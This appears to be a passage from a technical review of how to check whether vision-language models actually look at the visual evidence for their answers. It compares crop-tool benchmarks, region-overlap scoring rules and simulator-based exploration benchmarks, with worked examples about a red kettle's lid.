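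Most V\*Bench questions no longer need a second look. Gong and colleagues report 80.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B without any search procedure, and all nine models in the *VisualNeedle* experiments scored at least 75% on V\*Bench even when the crop tool returned only black images. When Wu and Xie built the test in 2023, shrinking the photos for the vision encoders of the time removed nearly all their fine detail. Some current models accept the same photos at full size, so they get much more detail on the first look.

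HR-Bench has larger photos, averaging about 4,000 and 5,700 pixels wide in its two versions, but Gemini 3 Flash now answers most of its questions too. Gong and colleagues measured 89.3% and 85.5% on the two versions, without recording any crops. *VisualNeedle* reports 86.0% with the crop tool. The two teams used different setups, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of the 33-point gain that the same model made on the newer questions.

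### What the gain from tools mixes together

Adding a crop tool changes several things at once, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40-point gain may reflect more than how well it searches. The model can decide that the first view isn't good enough, choose where to look next, and receive pixels that the first view may not have contained. It must also interpret several images together. Wang and colleagues tested 27 models on choosing their own views and found that the ability to read multiple images at once played a significant role.

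*VisualNeedle* prompts the model to use the crop tool whenever a detail is unclear and not to guess if it could inspect the region more closely. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would zoom in without that instruction when a user simply asks if the kettle has its lid. An evaluator who wants to know that should rerun the test with the prompt that users will have.

How much extra pixels contribute depends on how large the image was when it first reached the model. The *VisualNeedle* software shrinks only images that exceed 36 million pixels, so it doesn't shrink an image of average size. The model provider's software may then shrink the image, and the researchers don't report the size each model received.

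The detail setting could make a large difference. Under the resizing rules that OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra, an 86-pixel-wide target in a widescreen image of average size would be about 12 pixels wide at low detail, 50 at high detail and the full 86 at original detail. A crop would supply most of the information at low detail, but at original detail the model already has every pixel, and a crop can only enlarge the target and remove the clutter around it. A finding that one look is not enough therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. Running the no-tools condition at two settings would show how much of the difficulty comes from resizing.

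The researchers did separate extra pixels from the choice of place, in single runs with two models. They let GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro request crops as usual but returned randomly chosen regions instead:

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no tools | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Random regions returned | 23.7% | 25.7% |
| Requested regions returned | 31.2% | 56.0% |

Random regions raised both models' scores by 9.3 points. They helped because some happened to include the target. When the researchers excluded the target from these regions, both models scored lower than they had without tools. Receiving the regions they had requested raised scores by another 7.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 30.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The split between these two gains is rough, partly because a model that requests more regions is more likely to get the target by luck.

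### Many crops and few right answers

GPT-5.4 made 11.07 crops per question, three times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but scored lower, at 31.2%. An evaluator who measured diligence by counting crops would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

GPT-5.4 received at least one crop containing the whole target in 77% of its runs, almost exactly the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so looking in the wrong places wasn't its main problem. In those runs, the target first appeared after an average of 2.2 crops, and GPT-5.4 then made nearly ten more. It either didn't recognise the target or couldn't read it, and the call counts don't show which.

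A low crop count isn't a good sign in itself either. Qwen3-VL-235B made only 1.6 crops per question and gained 3 points from the tool, apparently because it often stopped before reaching the target.

Tools can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *VisualNeedle* compared runs with and without the tool and found that GPT-5.4 corrected 75 answers with it but spoiled 20 that it had got right from the whole image. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 129 and spoiled 15, and Qwen3-VL-235B corrected 26 and spoiled 17. Some answers would change between any two runs, so the tool didn't cause all the spoiled ones. Evaluators should still report both numbers, because a small net gain can hide many spoiled answers.

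When the researchers added image-processing tools such as denoising and edge detection, the accuracy of the three models they tested fell by 2 to 7 points in single runs. Training a model to crop didn't guarantee better results either. DeepEyes and ACTIVE-o3 are models of about 7 billion parameters trained for visual search or tool use. With tools, DeepEyes fell from 9.0% to 7.7%, or four fewer correct answers on 300 questions, while ACTIVE-o3 rose from 6.0% to 8.3%, or seven more.

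Effort and accuracy are also only loosely related in newer models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models code execution and image inspection tools for 161 tasks about scientific images, and runs each task three times. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. Artificial Analysis also found that models often answered incorrectly even after inspecting the images at length.

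### Questions with no single place to zoom in

Most *VisualNeedle* questions depend on one small region, so a sharp enough first view could eventually be enough to answer them. A question can also require more than one look if its evidence is spread across the image. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) tests this with three kinds of task: comparing two images, jumping from one clue to the next, and following a continuous line.

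*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, extends the idea in a benchmark called ActiveVision. It has 17 tasks with five questions each, in three families. Its designers generated each scene from known geometry, which gives an exact answer, and then used an image generator to make it look like a photograph. They chose tasks for which no short description of the picture would contain the answer. GPT-5.5 had the best score of the six models tested:

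| Family | Example | GPT-5.5 | People, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Count the loops in a tangle | 3 of 25 | 23.7 of 25 |
| Tracing | Follow a path through a hedge maze | 1 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Comparison | Find the outlines that differ | 5 of 35 | 33 of 35 |

GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% of the 85 questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%. The three human participants averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. The models' scores amount to nine and three correct answers, too few to rank them with any confidence, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large to be chance.

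More reasoning helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the highest setting increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, but made each question nearly a hundred times as expensive. Without reasoning, it scored 2.4% with or without the image.

Without tools, ActiveVision is a static test, and the inspection record contains a single view. Any repeated looking has to happen inside the model, where an evaluator can't log it. The errors do offer some clues:

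- In counting tasks, models undercounted, and the shortfall grew with the number of items.
- In three tracing tasks, models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none completed a single path exactly.
- In two comparison tasks, models missed 73–100% of the real differences but rarely reported false ones. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every difference.

A model that always answers "no difference" gets every identical pair right, so an evaluator should report accuracy on identical and different pairs separately.

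### When models write code to do the looking

A model can also write and run a program to measure the image. *An Exam for Active Observers* tested this with three coding agents. Claude Fable 5 answered 43 of 85 questions correctly (50.6%), up from 3. GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question and made dozens of tool calls.

The gains came mostly in comparison tasks, where a program can cut out two shapes and measure how well they match. Tracing stayed hard. GPT-5.5 solved 1 of 25 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Claude Fable 5 solved 10. No agent solved any of the questions about tangled loops.

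One failure shows why code doesn't remove the need to look. The picture shows a net of beads joined by strands on a cobbled surface, and the question is how many enclosed regions the net has. For a connected net, there is a simple formula:

regions = strands − beads + 1

The net had 77 strands and 68 beads, which gives 10 regions. GPT-5.5's program used colour to pick out the net, but it did not distinguish parts of the net from the cobblestones and counted 67 strands and 56 beads. The formula then gave 12, which the agent submitted. The program had also drawn the detected beads and strands on top of the picture, so a careful look at that drawing would have exposed the mistake.

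A script can produce a correct count that the model never checks against the picture, so scores with and without code need separate columns. Before the test, the evaluator has to decide whether the script's output satisfies the evidence requirement. The decision depends on whether the aim is to get the right count or to find out if the model can see it.

### How quickly these scores age

The *VisualNeedle* and ActiveVision results come from models released before the autumn of 2026, and later models are better at discerning fine detail. The September launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small interface elements in screenshots of professional software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. With a single look at the whole image, GPT-6 Astra can probably answer some questions that GPT-5.4 couldn't.

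The same gain may not carry over to scanning and tracing. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro in OpenAI's comparison, but only 3.5% on ActiveVision without code. For a new model, an evaluator should rerun the no-tools condition before interpreting any crops, and set aside the questions that the model now answers reliably from the first view.

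## Scoring zooms against marked image regions

A log of crops shows where a model zoomed. The simplest way to check whether it zoomed in the right place is to have annotators draw a box around the smallest region needed to answer the question, then compare the model's crops with that box. For the question about the red kettle's lid, the box would go around the top of the kettle, whether or not the lid is there.

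Scoring zooms against marked regions works for questions that one or a few spots can settle. When the correct answer is that there is no kettle anywhere in the kitchen, the evidence is the whole room, which no small box can represent. Benchmarks set in simulated rooms need a different evidence check for such questions.

### Four outcomes instead of one score

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduced ViEBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution photographs of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. Half are perception questions, which ask the model to identify a detail. The other half are reasoning questions, which also require background knowledge or several steps of logic. The boxes marking the relevant regions average 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions.

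ViEBench treats a zoom as a match if its overlap score with the box is above 0.5. Combining this with whether the answer was correct gives four outcomes, two of which are unsupported correct answers and supported wrong answers. These are the results for three of the seven open models in the study:

| Model and task | Correct overall | Correct, matching crop | Wrong, matching crop | Correct, no matching crop | Wrong, no matching crop |
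|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, perception | 79% | 41% | 3% | 38% | 18% |
| DeepEyes, reasoning | 60% | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| Mini-o3, perception | 73% | 65% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Mini-o3, reasoning | 58% | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, perception | 81% | 71% | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 74% | 56% | 13% | 17% | 15% |

On perception questions, DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-32B differ in accuracy by two percentage points, too small a gap to be meaningful with 100 questions. But DeepEyes gave nearly half of its correct answers without a matching crop, compared with about a ninth for Qwen3-VL-32B.

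Li and colleagues report that Mini-o3, a model trained to search over many rounds, found the marked region in 78% of cases on both perception and reasoning questions, but its accuracy fell from 73% on perception to 58% on reasoning. The two matching columns add up to 75% in both rows rather than 78%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that Mini-o3 can find the evidence but struggles to reason from it.

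A supported wrong answer can also be a misreading. In one of the paper's examples, a model called Pixel Reasoner zoomed in on the correct child but said the child was sitting when the child was standing. The four outcomes don't separate misreadings from errors of logic.

### A formula that accepts a crop of the whole image

ViEBench calculates two ratios and keeps the larger one:

score = max(shared area ÷ area of the marked region, shared area ÷ area of the crop)

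The first ratio is the share of the marked region that the crop covers. The second is the share of the crop that the marked region fills. Li and colleagues take the larger ratio so that both loose and tight crops can pass, but as a result almost any crop passes.

A 4000 × 3000 image has 12 million pixels, so a marked region covering 0.32% of it has 38,400 pixels, for example 240 × 160. A crop of half the image that contains the whole region has a first ratio of 1 and a score of 1. Intersection-over-union, the usual measure in object detection, divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. For this crop, it gives 38,400 ÷ 6,000,000 = 0.0064.

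The table compares the measures for this crop and four others:

| Crop | ViEBench score | Share of region covered | Intersection-over-union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 1 | 100% | 0.0032 |
| Half the image, containing the region | 1 | 100% | 0.0064 |
| 600 × 400 pixels, containing the region | 1 | 100% | 0.16 |
| 300 × 200 pixels, missing a tenth of the region | 0.90 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 20 × 20 pixels, inside the region | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |

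All five pass, although the first is not a zoom and the last might show a patch of plain metal from the side of a kettle.

If the marked regions were spread evenly, a model that always cropped the left half of the image would match the marked region on about half of the questions. The paper gives no rule for combining several crops, but if the best one counts, a model that cropped each quarter in turn would find a match on nearly every question.

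Real models may make little use of this loophole. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measured the final crops that two models made on V\*Bench. The median crop was 2.67% of the image for Pixel Reasoner and 4.74% for o3, and no crop exceeded a quarter of the image. The danger is greater if a developer uses the score as a training reward, because cropping the whole image would earn full marks every time.

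A large crop may also give the model no new detail. Suppose the software shrinks images to at most 1,000 pixels on the longer side. The 240-pixel-wide region is then 60 pixels wide both in the first view and in a 4000 × 1500 crop of the top half, because the two have the same longer side. The 600 × 400 crop doesn't need shrinking, so the region keeps its full width of 240 pixels.

### Stricter rules and the good crops they reject

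Intersection-over-union closes both loopholes, but it also gives sensible zooms low scores. The 600 × 400 crop in the table shows the whole detail with some context around it, which is about what a careful person would choose, yet it scores only 0.16. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that just 0.61% of the crops in their training data reached 0.5, the usual threshold in object detection. They argue that a good zoom often includes context, so it shouldn't have to fit the object tightly.

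Their own rule uses only the share of the marked region that the crops cover, and requires at least 75%. If a question has several marked regions, they take the best crop for each and average the results. The rule rejects the 20 × 20 crop but still accepts the whole image, so they checked crop sizes separately.

Two models with similar accuracy scored differently under the rule. On V\*Bench, o3 answered 85.9% of questions correctly and met the coverage requirement in 85% of its answers. Pixel Reasoner answered 80.5% correctly but met the requirement in 37%, so at least 43% of its answers were correct without sufficient coverage. Part of the gap is due to the threshold, because Pixel Reasoner's median final crop covered 55% of the marked object, which would pass at 50% and fail at 75%. The best-crop rule also helped o3, which averaged 3.0 crops per answer to Pixel Reasoner's 1.1.

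In *ZoomLynx*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply two stricter rules to a model's first crop. To pass "contain", the crop must cover the whole marked region. To pass "tight", it must also be no more than twice the region's area, which for a containing crop is equivalent to an intersection-over-union of at least 0.5. On their benchmark, Aperture-580, the best model they trained passed "contain" on 72% of the scored questions and "tight" on 22%.

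The 300 × 200 crop in the table fails the "contain" test, even though the missing tenth may not matter. For example, a crop that cuts off the edge of a kettle's lid is still good evidence that the kettle has its lid.

Scoring only the first crop also counts a model as failing when it corrects a bad first crop later. To test how often models recover, Wei and colleagues forced a first crop that covered less than a fifth of the marked region in 150 questions from Aperture-580. Their starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, went on to cover at least half of the region in 70% of the episodes. After training, the figure rose to between 89% and 93%.

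*CodeV* (2025) has GPT-4o look at each crop, so it needs no marked boxes and can accept a second view of the same evidence elsewhere in the image. An episode passes if at least one crop shows what the question asks about, and the final score is the share of correct answers that pass. *FaithEyes* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that this share is only about half for models that use image tools. However, *CodeV* prompts GPT-4o to judge whether the crop clearly shows "any objects/content mentioned in the question", so a crop of the kettle's base could pass for the kettle question.

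For most questions, a reasonable evidence requirement would be that a view contain most of the marked region, and that the region be large enough to read in the image the model receives. The evaluator can set the minimum size by checking what people can read. Under this rule, the 600 × 400 crop would pass, and the half-image crop would fail if the software had shrunk it too far. Applying the rule requires access to the crops, which Li and colleagues lacked for closed models. Rodriguez and Rohrbach avoided this problem by supplying their own zoom tool to o3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

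### Why a correct answer without a matching crop may not be a guess

A model that zooms in on the wrong place may still have read the detail from the full image, which it received with the question. In another of the ViEBench examples, a model called Thyme tried to zoom in on a child's hat, got background instead, and still named the hat's colour correctly. It may have guessed, or it may have seen the colour before it zoomed.

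Li and colleagues designed ViEBench so that the details would be too small to make out in the full image. But models without tools scored 51–75% on the perception questions, with InternVL3 scoring highest, and 49–69% on the reasoning questions. Some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, and the paper reports no blind test that would show how many. Even allowing for guessing, many of the questions probably don't require a zoom.

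DeepEyes' results fit this explanation. It zoomed in on every perception question and correctly answered 41 of the 44 with a matching crop (93%) and 38 of the 56 without one (68%). The 68% is within the range for models without tools. The higher accuracy with matching crops doesn't prove that the crops helped, because a detail that is easy to find may also be easy to read.

A model may also zoom only because the evaluator told it to. Rodriguez and Rohrbach required at least one crop before the final answer. When they later checked Pixel Reasoner's stored runs, they found that it had already given an answer before its first crop in 17% of them. Among the runs where they could compare this early answer with the final one, the two matched in 84%.

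In other benchmarks, the full image rarely contains enough readable detail. In *ZoomGain* (2026), adding an enlarged view of the evidence to the full image raised four models' accuracy by 44 to 48 points, with Qwen3.5-4B rising from 30% to 74%. A correct answer without a matching crop is more suspicious in such benchmarks than in ViEBench.

Aperture-580 labels its questions in advance by how much zooming they need. Some need no zoom, some need one, some need zooms on several regions, and 74 have no definite answer at any zoom level. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B zoomed on 75% of the questions that needed no zoom and 83% of those that did, so it zoomed almost as often when it didn't need to. After the first stage of training, the figures were 28% and 87%.

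These labels may not hold for a model with sharper vision, so the run without tools is still necessary. If the model reliably answers a question correctly from the full image but not in a blind test, an unmatched crop is no reason to call its answer a guess. It is also a mistake to assume that a matching crop produced the answer. *VisualNeedle* points out that a successful tool call doesn't show that the model relied on the returned image. Testing whether it did requires changing that image.

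### Episodes without a zoom

Thyme zoomed on only 16% of the perception questions in ViEBench, yet the paper reports it as finding the evidence on 38%.

The numbers make sense if the four outcomes cover only the episodes in which the model zoomed. There are 100 perception questions, so Thyme zoomed on 16 of them. All of its percentages are then whole numbers of episodes out of 16:

| Outcome | Reported share | Episodes out of 16 |
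|---|---|---|
| Correct, matching crop | 38% | 6 |
| Wrong, matching crop | 0% | 0 |
| Correct, no matching crop | 44% | 7 |
| Wrong, no matching crop | 19% | 3 |

The reasoning results fit too. Thyme zoomed on seven of the reasoning questions, and the reported shares of 29%, 0%, 57% and 14% correspond to two, zero, four and one out of seven. Li and colleagues don't say they calculated the shares only from questions where the model zoomed, but it would also explain why Thyme's two "correct" outcomes add up to 82% on perception while its overall accuracy is 77%.

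On this reading, Thyme inspected the marked region in 6 of 100 perception questions, not 38. Counting episodes without a zoom as lacking a matching crop would raise its unsupported correct answers from 44% to 71%. Li and colleagues also conclude from the 57% figure that Thyme's zooms on reasoning questions are often redundant, but on this reading that figure would represent four episodes.

Neither way of counting fairly scores a model that zooms only when necessary. Evaluators should report "no zoom" as a fifth outcome, with its own accuracy, and give the number of episodes used to calculate each percentage.

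### Asking the model to mark the evidence

Some benchmarks require the model to draw the boxes itself. *DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a diagram, a question and the correct answer, and the model must box everything a person would need to verify that answer. On a bar chart, this might include the bar, its label and the axis. The test set has 2,445 questions about charts, maps, circuits, infographics and scientific diagrams.

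The main score is the intersection-over-union between the area covered by all the model's boxes and the area covered by all the annotators' boxes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 23.8% on AI2D, a set of science diagrams. The best averages on the other five sources ranged from 5.5% on infographics to 28.4% on one of the two map sets.

These scores partly measure how precisely a model can write coordinates. If a model draws a box of the right size around a 40 × 20 pixel label but places it 10 pixels too far right and 5 too low, the intersection-over-union is only 0.39. The same error on a 400 × 200 box gives 0.91. The prompt also affects the scores. On charts, Claude Opus 4.6's best single box had an average overlap of 8.6% when the model listed the evidence before boxing it, and 35.7% when it drew boxes and then revised them.

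People can also disagree about which boxes are correct. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of regions can be equally valid. On samples of 100 questions from each of two sources, annotators agreed 73–87% of the time about whether a selection covered the necessary evidence. They chose from existing boxes, so these figures don't include disagreement about where to draw them.

*DRAGON* can't show whether a model looked at the evidence before answering, because the experiment gives the model the answer and asks it to box the supporting regions. For the same reason, the experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that models often answer correctly without identifying those regions. A model told that the red kettle has no lid could box the top of the kettle without having checked for a lid, because the question and answer together describe what to box.

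A model can also answer from evidence that it fails to mark. In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave models the relevant pages of scientific papers and asked them to box the regions needed to answer a question. To score the boxes, they matched each one with at most one annotated region, added up the overlaps, and divided by the number of boxes or annotated regions, whichever was larger. If a model draws three boxes for two regions, and two of the boxes match with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8, it scores (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.47. Covering the page with extra boxes therefore lowers the score.

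Yu and colleagues then cropped the boxed regions and passed them to a fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, to answer the question:

| Model drawing the boxes | Average overlap | Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from those crops | Model's own accuracy from the whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 7% | 7% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 41% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36% | 51% | 70% |

Qwen3.5-27B reached 77% with the annotators' regions, so most of Kimi K2.5's low score comes from its boxes. Kimi K2.5 answered 80% of the questions from the pages, so it could evidently use them, but its boxes rarely contained the evidence. It may have had trouble with the coordinate format, since it had the best average on charts in *DRAGON*. An evaluator who treated its boxes as a record of what it used would have concluded that it answered most questions without evidence.

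The inspection record should include crops from a tool, because the model received those images before it answered. It should exclude boxes that the model draws on request, which are part of its output, like the sentences in its explanation.

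## Scoring the exploration of a three-dimensional scene

To establish that a kitchen contains no red kettle, a model has to look at every surface and inside every closed cupboard. An evaluator can check whether it did so in a simulator, because the software that draws the model's views also records the position and room of every object in the scene. After each action, the evaluator can log the room the camera was in, the containers the model had opened, the objects in the picture the model received, and how many pixels each object filled.

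Many benchmarks use this information only to work out the correct answers. ESI-BENCH (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, derives its answers from the simulator's record of object positions, rooms and states such as how full a container is. ROAM-Bench (Ran and colleagues) also uses the simulator to check whether the model saw the evidence it needed.

### The evidence requirement for the kettle

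Suppose the question "Does the red kettle in this kitchen have its lid?" comes from a simulated home with two kettles. Before any model runs, the evaluator could write the evidence requirement like this:

| Level | What the inspection record must contain | How the simulator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The camera entered the kitchen. If the kettle was in a cupboard, the model opened the cupboard before seeing the kettle. | Camera position and log of opened containers |
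| Entity | At least one view shows the red kettle, and not just the other one, at a recognisable size. | The kettle's ID number and its pixel count |
| Part | At least one view shows the kettle's rim, unobstructed and large enough to tell a lid from an opening. | Pixel count of the rim |

The last row requires a view of the rim because a missing lid cannot be seen. If it required a view of the lid instead, no episode with a lidless kettle could meet it, and every correct "no" would count as unsupported. If there is no red kettle, the second and third rows do not apply, and the first must cover every place in the kitchen where a kettle would fit.

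Few benchmarks check all three levels. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that does, MM-CreativityBench. Its 333 tasks involve using everyday objects in unusual ways, such as cutting tape with the serrated edge of a key. The model starts with a picture of the scene. It can then open an object, which returns a full view and a list of parts, or open a part, which returns a close-up.

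GPT-5.4 had opened only 51% of the objects and 42% of the parts it named correctly, while Qwen3-VL-32B had opened all of them. Even so, Qwen3-VL-32B found the right object and part in just 24% of tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.4. As with an unmatched crop, an unopened part doesn't prove that the model guessed. The close-ups are also ready-made, so this benchmark doesn't test whether a model would find a good angle itself.

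### What a model can do in ROAM-Bench

ROAM-Bench has 250 tasks in 27 furnished environments, including homes, offices and shops. Each environment has 1 to 13 rooms and 45 to 604 objects. The model controls a humanoid robot that can walk, sidestep, turn, tilt its camera, open and close things, and pick objects up and put them down.

The model chooses one action at a time. After each action, it receives a new 768 × 432 pixel picture and the robot's body measurements, such as whether the gripper closed on something. It receives no text identifying the room it is in or naming any object. In tasks about searching and handling objects, it can select a point in the latest picture and walk there. In tasks about distances and directions, it has to specify each movement in metres or degrees. The limit is 25 actions per room, or 100 for a four-room home.

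The tasks come in 11 types, which fall into five groups. Ran and colleagues wrote a separate evidence requirement for each type, and a stronger version that adds further checks. These are examples from each group:

| Group | Tasks | Example | Required evidence | The stronger check adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects and rooms | 49 | Which of these objects are on the nightstand? | A view of the nightstand and its contents | Clear views that confirm what rests on what |
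| Counting | 38 | How many mugs are in this home? | A view of every mug, and a look into every room | A visit to every room and a clear view of every mug |
| Distances and sizes | 77 | How wide is the gap between these two pieces of furniture? | A view of both pieces | Depth measurements from the model's viewpoints that give the right width |
| Directions | 56 | In which direction is one object from another, facing a third? | A view of all three objects | Positions measured from those views that give the right direction |
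| Moving objects | 30 | Put this object over there | Picking up the right object, then placing it at the destination | The object resting on the destination after release |

The evaluator scores each episode as 1 or 0 on three things. Outcome (A) is whether the answer or the final state of the scene is correct. Required evidence (N) is whether the record meets the evidence requirement. Stronger corroboration (S) is whether it also passes the additional checks, so an episode can't pass S without passing N. The main score is strict success:

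strict success = A × N

The product is 1 only if the answer is correct and the required evidence is in the record.

Each object has an ID, so two views of the same mug count as one mug. The requirement for rooms is looser, and a model meets it if the camera entered the room or if one object inside was visible enough from outside. A glimpse of a chair through a doorway would be enough, so this is a weak test of whether the model searched the room thoroughly. An evaluator would need a stricter test for a question such as whether a kitchen has any red kettles.

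None of the 11 types is about a missing part such as a lid, so ROAM-Bench covers the scene and entity levels of the kettle requirement but not the part level.

### From 183 correct answers to 173 strict successes

GPT-6 Astra answered 73.2% of the tasks correctly, which is 183 of 250. It met the evidence requirement in 83.6%, or 209, and achieved strict success in 69.2%, or 173. These three numbers fix the rest:

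| GPT-6 Astra | Required evidence met | Not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 173 | 10 | 183 |
| Wrong | 36 | 31 | 67 |
| Total | 209 | 41 | 250 |

The 10 in the top row are its unsupported correct answers, and the 36 below the 173 are its supported wrong answers.

In the next table, the same model looks much more careful than the others. The last column uses the stronger check. The human results come from a sample of 100 tasks, with one person attempting each.

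| Model | Correct | Strict success | Unsupported correct answers | Wrong after passing the stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2% | 69.2% | 10 | 27 of 170 (16%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 46.8% | 30 | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.4% | 40.0% | 36 | 45 of 132 (34%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.0% | 31.6% | 31 | 41 of 103 (40%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 28.4% | 39 | 53 of 116 (46%) |
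| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 19.2% | 38 | 37 of 78 (47%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19.2% | 10.4% | 22 | 43 of 59 (73%) |
| People | 84% | 84% | 0 | 3 of 73 (4%) |

### The 206 unsupported correct answers

The seven models gave 820 correct answers, of which 206 (25%) were unsupported. These unsupported answers were not necessarily guesses, since 106 of them came from a single type of task in which the models had no need to guess.

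In these path-integration tasks, the model has to find two landmarks and then say where its starting point lies relative to its current position and heading. Every round, it also receives a plot of the robot's route, which is enough to work out the direction without the landmarks. The models answered 180 of the 210 episodes correctly, but in 106 of those 180 they had not seen both landmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 26 of 30 correctly but saw both landmarks in only five of those 26. The check therefore measures whether the model followed the instruction to find the landmarks, so Ran and colleagues report these cases separately.

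Without path integration, 100 of 640 correct answers (16%) were unsupported. GPT-6 Astra's count of unsupported answers fell from 10 to six, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 38 to 17. Anyone writing an evidence requirement should check in advance whether the answer follows from something else the model receives.

People who reviewed the remaining 100 cases found that 85 lacked a view of a required object and nine lacked part of the required search. In another seven, the checker could not verify how an object had been placed at the start, which says little about the model. (One case falls under two headings.)

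Two of the counting cases show how these failures can differ. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported six mirrors but saw only five, missing the one in the guest lounge. It may have counted one mirror twice or guessed that there was another. Kimi K3.1 Pro correctly reported four side tables and had seen all four, but it had not looked into the steam room, so it had no basis for ruling out a fifth.

The largest group, with 27 cases, consists of questions about which of several objects is nearest to another. The model must view every candidate, but a model that misses one can still pick the right object from the others. GPT-5.6 Sol answered six of these 17 questions correctly, but did not view every candidate in any of those six.

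Lenient marking probably accounts for some of the 13 cases about distances between objects. ROAM-Bench accepts an answer within 2 metres or 20% of the true distance, whichever is larger, so "6 metres" counts as correct for any true distance from 4 to 8 metres. Narrowing the range would let through fewer lucky answers but reject more honest estimates. When two people estimated distances from pictures that showed both objects, 37 of their 40 estimates fell within the normal range and 25 within a range half as wide.

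### Wrong answers with the evidence in the record

Supported wrong answers are a bigger problem. Across the seven models, 290 (36%) of the 800 episodes that passed the stronger check still ended in a wrong answer.

The models struggled with different kinds of question. GPT-6 Astra was wrong in 12 of the 27 counting episodes that passed the stronger check, but in only four of the 68 about distances and sizes. Seeing every mug isn't enough to count the mugs across several rooms, because a model also has to work out which views show the same mug. The two Claude models had the most trouble with gaps between furniture. After passing the check, Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 11 of 13 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 misjudged all nine.

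Some of these may not be failures to interpret a clear view. For distances and sizes, the stronger check uses depth measurements, but the models received only colour pictures. The pictures do seem to contain enough information for a person, because 35 of 40 human estimates of gap widths from colour views were close enough to count as correct.

The other reason is memory. ROAM-Bench credits a view from any point in the episode, but at each decision the model sees only the pictures from the 20 most recent rounds, plus any older ones it chooses to retrieve. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 44 actions per episode. A mug it saw in the fifth round would be in the inspection record, but when the model answered, it might have only a note it had written to itself. Supplying the missing views before the final answer raised accuracy for all seven models, but many errors remained.

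Object IDs also show when the model acts on the wrong object. In 116 of the 210 episodes about moving objects, the model never picked up the right one, and in 102 of these it picked up a wrong one and didn't correct the mistake. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pick up a kettle that was out of reach, repositioned the robot, failed again, and later picked up a different object. The gripper reports only that it is holding something, so the model has to check the picture to see what it is.

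### When the stronger check rejects good evidence

People answered 84 of their 100 tasks correctly and met the evidence requirement in all 84. They passed the stronger check in only 73 of the 100, and 3 of those 73 ended in a wrong answer, so 14 of the 84 correct answers failed the stronger check.

This may be because the rules require more views than most people would need. In counting tasks, the stronger check requires the camera to enter every room, but someone standing in a doorway can see the whole of a small bathroom. When the task is to judge a room's area, the camera has to face at least three of four directions inside the room, but a person may need only one good look from the corner.

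If strict success required the stronger check, the human score would fall from 84% to 70% and GPT-6 Astra's from 69.2% to 57.2%. Both would lose about a sixth of their successes, mostly for reasons that may have nothing to do with guessing. The stronger check is more useful for sorting wrong answers. When an episode passes it and the answer is still wrong, "the model didn't look properly" is a much less likely explanation. (Ran and colleagues also had a person audit both checks, which mostly agreed with the human verdicts.)

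### Letting the camera move anywhere

A robot's camera stays at roughly one height, which can make it hard to see into a pot or read the underside of a box. *E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by letting the model move the camera in any direction, including up and down, and turn and tilt it. The model has at most 25 steps, and each step moves the camera 25 centimetres or rotates it by 30 degrees.

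The 99 scenes are reconstructions of real rooms made with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a room as a large number of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from any position. It preserves small print that older reconstructions blur, so a question can be about the label on a carton of eggs, but the model can't open or move anything. Annotators marked which viewpoints are sufficient to answer each question, in place of an automatic evidence check. Filtering the questions and marking the viewpoints took about 1,120 hours.

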